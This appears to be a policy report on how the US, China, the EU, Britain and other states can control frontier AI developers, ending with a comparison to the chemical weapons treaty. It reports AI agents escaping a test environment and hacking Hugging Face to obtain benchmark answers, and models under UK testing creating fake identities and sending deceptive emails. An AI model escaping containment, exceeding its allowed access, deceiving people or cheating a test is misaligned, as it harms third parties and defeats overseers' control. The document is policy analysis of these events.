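The US government could at least try to seize Anthropic, because the company, most of its staff and most of its servers are in the United States. Other governments have less leverage. A state can put pressure on a developer that is based there, runs its computing there, sells a lot there or depends on something made there. China can put pressure on Chinese developers because they are based there. The European Union has a large market, Britain has part of Google DeepMind and a good testing institute, and most countries have very little leverage.

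### China's powers over its own developers

In China, a company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. Interim measures in force since August 2023 cover any generative AI service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes every general-purpose chatbot. The company must submit its own security assessment and details of its algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the national standard, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

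China's regulator had registered 346 AI services by the end of March 2025. Registration is officially a filing, but it works as a licence because a company that launches without it breaks the law. The test mostly concerns the content a model generates, and much less what the model could help someone do. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover training or a developer's use of its own model for research.

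The Chinese state also owns small stakes in some developers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A single director can't outvote the other two, but can learn of plans early and tell officials about them. How often such directors change a decision is not public. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, took money from city-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025. Chinese law also requires private companies to accommodate a Communist Party branch if their employees set one up.

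Chinese officials also have some control over where AI researchers travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. By May 2026 leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg reports that Wu (吳, 2026) summarises in *愈管愈寬* ("Ever wider control"). New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who may endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

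The details of who is on the list come from anonymous sources, but the rules are public. Chinese engineers can resign, as Anthropic's could after a seizure, but the rules let officials stop them from taking their knowledge abroad. The US government mostly lacks this power.

Beijing can also influence developers through their access to chips, and has sometimes added its own restrictions to American export controls. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding should use only domestic AI chips. Neither instruction was published as a rule. These instructions affect training more directly than the chatbot rules do, since a developer that has to switch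 to less capable chips will train more slowly or train a smaller model.

### The Manus takeover

Manus makes AI agents rather than frontier models, but its case is the best evidence of how far Beijing will go to stop a foreign takeover. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In 2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

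In the spring of 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order*). In August Manus told some users that it was becoming independent again and would delete any data they had generated since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

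Although the buyer was formally American and the seller Singaporean, China's order worked, unlike the American order over Musical.ly, probably because China had practical leverage. Meta's social networks don't operate in China, but advertisers based there supplied about 11 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Manus' founders are Chinese and may well want to go home. Suing in China would have been little help, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final.

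### Exporting a model from China

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of these technologies must register before they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license it for use abroad
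- let a foreign entity become its owner or controller
- do anything else that the ministry tells them to register.

Manus falls under the third case. The fourth gives officials some of the flexibility that the US Commerce Department gets from "is-informed" letters. However, registration only requires a company to report the deal and doesn't by itself let the ministry block it.

The draft treats remote access in nearly the opposite way to how Commerce did in June. Foreigners can keep using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model contains controlled technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls apply when a company deploys the model itself overseas. Under the same rule, the United States could have controlled exports of Fable's weights without cutting off Anthropic's foreign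 customers.

The draft also covers biotechnology and solar power, and across all sectors it would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for 26. It would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code and require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, published by the news site 凤凰网 (2026). Developers releasing AI technology as open source would get a licence automatically, more or less as soon as they apply. It isn't obvious how the rules would treat an open model that is very good at finding flaws, since the ministry wants to encourage open releases but control that skill.

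### Is Beijing's control complete?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights, which puts the models beyond Beijing's control too. This is the usual counterexample to the common assumption that Chinese developers do whatever the government wants. In *Will China crack down on open weight models* (2026), Webster notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and that the releases have continued.

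Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. They also discussed limits on funding for start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes one option, which was to stop foreigners from downloading model weights but still sell them access. The October draft was much milder. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

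But Chinese companies' release of open weights is weaker evidence of commercial freedom than it looks, because Beijing also favors it and outsiders can't tell whether the companies had a choice. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* explains that foreign developers improve the models for free, which partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. In July, President Xi Jinping publicly called for more "open source and openness".

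Cases where the company and the government wanted different things are more informative. Manus moved to Singapore and took American money, and Beijing intervened only after Meta had bought it. Officials had to tell ByteDance and Alibaba to stop seeking Nvidia's chips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, two of China's best-known developers were sending Chinese users' data to an American company without the regulator's knowledge.

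Chinese developers have considerable freedom, but only until an official objects. Beijing has more control than Washington over public releases at home, foreign ownership and researchers' travel. Its power over training is harder to judge. No published rule requires developers to get approval for a training run, and no developer is publicly known to have sought it. But a developer that needs chips, data-centre space and permission to travel would be unwise to ignore an official request to stop a run.

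### The European Union's power over its market

None of the leading developers is based in the EU, whose best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris. The EU's power over developers comes mainly from its market. A developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model there must comply with the AI Act, wherever it trained the model.

Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of such models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training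 took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. Neither the US federal government nor any of the three American states with reporting laws can demand notice that early. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't use the notice to halt the training run. A developer that kept a model entirely for its own research would probably not have to notify the Commission.

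Until August 2026 the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since then its AI Office has had four main powers, which Gao (高, 2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"):

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
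4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The provider can defend itself before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

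The Act's powers over general-purpose models started on time, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now start in December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

The AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers a "simple request for information", with extra questions for providers of models that carry systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, describes the requests as more demanding than the name suggests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. The August date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler's firm represents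 such providers in the EU. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers.

The AI Office may struggle to do much more with its current staff. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, Gao reports. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help a little.

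A developer can also keep a model out of the European market instead of complying with EU rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. Companies usually comply when the demand is modest. In 2023, for example, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. A developer would have much more reason to resist an order to weaken a flagship model or delay it for months, and even if it complied, the order would apply only in Europe. The developer might choose to change the model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

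### Britain's testers and investment screeners

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but has no statutory power to demand access to them. It relies on agreements that a court would not enforce, including its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The agreements have nevertheless given the institute very good access. In July 2026 it tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key safeguards switched off and with access to the internet. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos, Nolan reported. They created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute is now building better controls for its tests.

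The EU has the opposite problem, with the power to demand a model but few people to examine it. Britain's arrangement may currently be better for finding out what a model can do, but if the result is bad, ministers can only ask the developer to wait or tell the US government. The arrangement also depends on the US government. As written, the June order would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting the institute's British staff use either model, unless officials made an exception that they haven't announced.

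Britain has firmer powers over ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must get approval before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. A deal completed without approval is legally void. Ministers have 30 working days for an initial review and up to 75 more if they investigate, and they can block the deal, impose conditions or order the buyer to undo it. A party that objects can ask a judge to review the decision, though judges tend to defer to ministers on national security.

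The Act also covers purchases and licences of assets such as intellectual property, which makes it broader in one respect than American investment screening. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could arguably examine a transfer of DeepMind's technology out of its British company. But they can't use the Act to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which put Britain's leading AI developer under American ownership, because the Act reaches back only to November 2020. They also can't use it to stop a training run that involves no deal.

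### States with no frontier developer

When Anthropic took down Fable and Mythos in June 2026, people outside the United States lost access to the models because of a decision their own governments had no say in. Even close allies could only complain to the US government. None had a law that could make Anthropic restore the service, and Anthropic could have faced American penalties for doing so.

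The best-documented response came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, whose lawsuit ended without a ruling. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* predicted that organisations would explore models from Mistral, Canada's Cohere or Chinese developers, and that governments would choose partners for national AI projects more carefully. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could help Chinese rivals sell abroad. These were forecasts made while the controls were in force or ending, and 18 days was hardly long enough for a ministry to replace a supplier. Known accounts of how the suspension ended describe talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department and don't mention any foreign government taking part.

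A country can partly protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own servers, because neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch that copy off. The copy will usually be some months behind the best closed models, however, and the country still needs chips, which may require an American licence.

Small markets have some power to keep a model out. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. xAI tightened its restrictions within days, and both countries restored access within a month. British, European and Californian authorities were also pressing the company, so the blocks were not the only reason for the change. A government that wants to block a service at home mostly needs cooperation from local internet providers, but to keep a service that another state has suspended,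 it needs the cooperation of the developer, which has to obey its own home government.

Some states have no frontier developer but host data centres. In May 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced a very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates could cut the campus's electricity or refuse permission to expand it, which would hurt OpenAI if it were short of computing power. But OpenAI could move the work elsewhere, and the Emirates would risk losing the American chip licences that make the campus possible.

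States that are home to makers of scarce equipment have a different kind of leverage. Taiwan could cut off every leading developer's supply of new chips by stopping TSMC's exports, but doing so would devastate its own economy and anger the country it relies on for its defence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. At American urging, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. This has held back Chinese developers, but only slowly, by limiting the chips they can get.

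| Position | Examples | What the state can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | United States, China | Stop a release, withdraw a model worldwide, block a sale of the company | Founders may leave early, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Host of computing | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Cut power, refuse permits | The developer can move its work, and the host may need American chips |
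| Maker of scarce equipment | Taiwan, Netherlands | Withhold chips or the machines that make them | High cost to itself, slow effect |
| Large market | European Union | Demand information and access, restrict a model locally, fine | The developer can leave or launch later |
| None of these | Most countries | Block a service at home, switch to another model | Little to offer or withhold |

A state can hold several of these positions at once. The United States holds most of them, which is why one letter from Commerce could change what people in Canada were able to use. Nearly all the powers in the table let a state stop something. If the AI Office restricted an American model in Europe, or Washington suspended it, the other couldn't order it back onto the European market. When governments disagree about a model, the stricter one therefore tends to prevail wherever it has power, and normally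 only the home state can prevail everywhere.

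## What the existing powers do not reach

Most leading developers are American, so the US government's powers are the best test of how much control a state already has. Nearly all of those powers apply when a developer releases a model, sells it or takes an investor's money. Few of them therefore apply to a company while it is training a model or using one only for its own research.

The table rates the main American levers against the six things a state might control. "Formal" means a law gives officials some power over the decision, even if lawyers dispute how much. "Leverage" means officials can only make a developer worse off for refusing. A right to receive information alone counts as neither. Officials could in theory use any lever as a threat over any decision, so the table counts leverage only where they have done so or have an obvious opportunity to.

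| Lever | Training | Internal use | Public release | Particular customers | Government use | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Neither: a training run at home exports nothing | Formal, for foreign staff only | Formal but disputed: a letter took Fable offline | Formal but disputed for remote access | Neither: a sale to a US agency exports nothing | Neither: shares are not exports |
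| State safety laws | Neither: no notice of a run, no power to stop it | Formal, but only over limits the developer wrote | Formal, but only over limits the developer wrote | Neither: no say over who buys | Neither: no say over federal buyers | Neither: New York only asks who the owners are |
| Voluntary review | Neither: it starts when a model is nearly finished | Leverage: limits on staff use for up to 30 days | Leverage: GPT-5.6 waited 13 days | Leverage: officials influence partner lists | Neither: officials get access only for testing | Neither: it concerns models, not shares |
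| Defence contracts and exclusion | Leverage: the Pentagon can penalise refusals trained into a model | Neither: contracts cover the buyer's use | Neither: Anthropic kept selling to the public | Formal, for contractors' defence work | Formal: officials can drop a supplier but not make it sign | Neither: a buyer gets no shares |
| Investment screening | Leverage, if the developer needs one particular investor | Leverage, for the same reason | Neither: it examines deals, not models | Neither: customers are not investors | Neither: it doesn't cover purchasing | Formal: the president can block or undo a deal |
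| Security clearances | Neither: ordinary training needs none | Neither: ordinary research needs none | Leverage: few staff can check a classified test | Neither: ordinary customers need none | Formal: no clearance, no classified work | Leverage: a foreign owner can cost a company its clearance |
| Defense Production Act | Formal but untested: other work could get priority in a data centre | Neither: officials can only demand information | Neither: it secures supply and doesn't ban sales | Formal: government orders can go first | Formal: it can compel supply, but probably not retraining | Neither: the power to requisition lapsed in 1953 |

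Officials have the most power over government use of frontier AI and the least over training. Their only formal power over training rests on an untested reading of the Defense Production Act. Their two formal powers over developers' internal use of their own models are narrow, because one covers only foreign employees and the other covers only developers' voluntary promises.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

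In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

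According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. A review before release would therefore not have covered it. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but OpenAI would have written the summary itself, and no official is publicly known to have had any warning.

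*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Officials were busy with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, for much of that time. From 26 June to 9 July, OpenAI was holding it back from the public at the government's request and answering officials' questions about it.

A duty to report would not have stopped the attack either, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office includes this detail. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

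Suppose an official in Washington had somehow learned of the danger on 1 July. The Commerce Department could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from the model by letter, but American employees could have continued the test. The president could have used the Defense Production Act to demand information. Neither power clearly allowed the government to order OpenAI to stop the test. California's attorney general could have asked a judge for an emergency order, but would have needed evidence that only OpenAI had. The official's best option was probably to ask OpenAI to stop, since the company had just agreed to a request about GPT-5.6.

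OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. It then asked for an outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That is reassuring, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. No federal agency is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to change anything.

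### California's lawsuit

The strongest official response came from California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

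OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. A judge might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices. More importantly, Bonta is asking for an order to stop the practices. It could govern how OpenAI runs its internal experiments, which almost nothing in the table does. But Bonta would have to win the case first, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

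### The powers that Amodei wants governments to have

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI development but wants to slow it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would do:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
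2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait before the developer could use it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
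5. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards than cap computing power. The investor Michael Parekh points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that this approach, combined with the blocking power, comes close to a "license to train". An agency could then stop a training run even when no harm was imminent.

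Nearly everything new in the outline concerns training and internal use, the two weakest areas in the table. This is decent evidence that the gap is real, because the government has used two of its strongest powers against Amodei's company, and he knows what they did not reach. The outline also proposes a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would have helped Anthropic in June.

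Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. OpenAI's proposal, published hours after Amodei's, calls for shared limits on capability but does not specify a government role or a means of enforcement, Parekh notes. The companies made these decisions themselves, and each can reverse the ones it made.

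### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to regulate. Axios reported that David Sacks used the phrase for Amodei's November plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from the rules, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei had already acknowledged the accusation in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

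The charge against compulsory testing and embedded evaluators is fairly strong. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for them, while a start-up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

The charge of self-interest is weaker against the waiting period, which would hold back the company with the strongest model, arguably Anthropic in December 2026, and give the others time to catch up. It would also be odd for Anthropic to want the blocking power out of self-interest, given who ran the government when the company published the plan. Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether officials can stop a dangerous training run today. They matter more for who should write the thresholds.

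### The bills in Congress

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act responds most directly to the break-in. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

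The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. On that description, the power could apply to a prototype like OpenAI's, because it depends on what a model does and not on whether it is for sale. It would still have come too late in July unless someone had noticed the attack sooner. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who may order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The definition could also be a problem in practice, since agents often do unintended things and officials would have wide discretion over which of them count as "risky".

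The FRONTIER Act is another early attempt to deal with these problems. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add safeguards, such as access to the courts, which would also cover restrictions on open-weight models, whichever statute officials used to impose them.

### Who would do the checking

A power to block training is only useful if officials can tell which runs to block. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in June that the Trump administration had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan may be partisan, but the available budget and staffing figures also suggest that governments have few resources for this work. In 2024 Congress set aside up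 to $10 million for the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single funding round that October. The EU, which has much stronger legal powers, began enforcing them with 36 people in its model-evaluation unit.

Reviewing public releases may be manageable. If five developers each released four models a year and every review took 30 days, fewer than two reviews would be under way on an average day. Reviewing internal models would add to that number, and only the developers know by how much. Worse, Fatima Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI with little human involvement). Those are the two dangers that most need attention before release.

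The government has weapons experts and classified intelligence, but it depends on developers for access to models, testing methods and people who know how to use them. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop its methods with the companies. Fatima Khan argues that this dependence is a choice, since the government could acquire what it lacks, and warns that a regulator that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most.

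The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that the government also needs the developers' products. An agency that relies on a model has a reason not to shut down its maker. The developers depend on the government too. PYMNTS reports that one policy adviser told Politico they seemed to be "walking on eggshells" around the White House for fear of export controls.

### Published weights and companies that move

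Nobody can recall published weights, so a kill switch works only on computers the developer controls. Open weights also limit what officials gain by restricting closed models. If Chinese models, many of them open, stay about seven months behind American ones, permanently keeping a closed model off the market would delay public access to its abilities by well under a year. The delay might be longer for hacking, the skill that worries officials most, because the gap looked wider there in the 2026 test of Kimi K3.

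Developers might also leave the country to escape a strict law. Manus moved from China to Singapore with little more than its staff and software. A frontier developer would find this much harder, because it needs enormous data centres, and a new host country would need American licences for many of the chips. The Commerce Department could also treat sending the weights abroad as an export. The developer's researchers could leave more easily. Relocation is therefore a credible threat from a small company or a group of employees, but much less credible from OpenAI.

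### How quickly Congress could act

A determined state could arguably fill these legal gaps with one statute. Congress did something similar with the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed 75 days after North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. A law licensing training runs would need to define the runs it covers, name an agency and set a penalty, and several of the pending bills already contain drafts of these provisions.

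Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders want AI legislation. Professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and an override needs two-thirds of each house. Another professor, Shobita Parthasarathy, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The White House is separately considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even bills with wide support can be slow to become law. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House overwhelmingly in January and still wasn't law in December.

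Congress's power to legislate gives developers a reason to be careful even before Congress uses it, if they expect a harsh law after the next disaster. That may partly explain the companies' voluntary delays this autumn, but sincere worry or a wish to look responsible could explain them equally well, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The power does not yet amount to control over training, because no official can use it to stop a run today and companies can take the threat of a law less seriously when a veto is possible.

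A statute would also fix some gaps much faster than others. Within a few weeks, Congress could create the authority to block a training run, but hiring evaluators and developing reliable tests would probably take years, and no law would bring back published weights. Congress's power to legislate is therefore most useful against dangers that build up slowly enough for it to notice them, and would not have helped Hugging Face in July.

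## What the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties did to private firms

A treaty can get a legislature to act without waiting for a disaster, because the government has promised other governments that it will pass a law. Governments already regulated chemical companies and licensed nuclear ones before they signed the treaties that sent international inspectors into both industries. Three questions help show what each treaty changed: whether the state gained power over firms, whether it gave up freedom of its own, and whether outsiders got to see inside the firms.

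### What a chemical plant has to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also covers ordinary factories, because some chemicals used in weapons have peaceful uses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

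The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and their immediate ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have many. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The reporting threshold is one ton for most Schedule 2 chemicals, 30 tons for Schedule 3 and generally 200 tons for the fourth group, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing held two weeks before the treaty took effect. Breweries, oil refineries and makers of plastics are exempt.

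Plants above the thresholds send declarations to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024. Its inspectors could visit 5,072 of them, in 80 countries.

A routine inspection doesn't imply suspicion. It checks that a plant's declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carried out 200 routine inspections in 2024. Inspectors recommended adding information to declarations in 108 cases, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. They visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but only 137 of the 4,441 plants open to inspection in the fourth group. At that rate, a plant in the fourth group can expect a visit about once every 32 years on average.

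Before the pandemic, the OPCW did 241 industry inspections a year. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 for 2025 and warns that travel costs and poor security may prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 planned for 2026.

A challenge inspection, by contrast, starts with an accusation. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not. No state is publicly known to have done so.

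### The American law of 1998

The convention needed an implementing law before it could bind American chemical companies. Environmental and workplace-safety officials could already enter plants for their own purposes, and the Commerce Department could block some sales abroad. But officials had no general power to make private plants report to the OPCW or admit its inspectors. Congress created that power with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, 18 months after the convention took effect. Routine inspections of private American plants didn't begin until 2000.

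Suppose a company called Larkfield makes 500 tons of phosgene a year in Ohio. Under the Act and the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), an inspection would go roughly like this:

1. Larkfield files its yearly declaration. If it wilfully refuses, it faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000, and the people responsible could go to prison for up to a year.
2. The OPCW selects the plant by a weighted random draw. The State Department normally has six hours to tell Larkfield after learning of the inspection.
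3. Larkfield may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then has to get a warrant from a judge, who must grant it if the government shows that the selection followed the rules.
4. The inspectors arrive with federal officials, including an FBI agent. Staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them.
5. If Larkfield still blocks an authorised inspection, it can be fined up to $25,000 for each day it does so.

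If a firm does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

Congress also protected trade secrets. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors can't examine a company's financial, pricing, personnel or research data. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. A company that can show an inspection exposed its secrets may sue the US government, which then has to disprove the claim. An American official who leaks confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years.

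The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no right to refuse challenge inspections. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accused Congress of trying to weaken the treaty's verification provisions. The president's power to refuse supports that accusation, since other governments could copy it.

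Britain also requires a licence from anyone who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year.

### Why the industry supported it

The Chemical Manufacturers Association spent about 20 years working with the US government on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Its 193 member companies had more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Members helped to draft the inspection rules and tested them at real plants.

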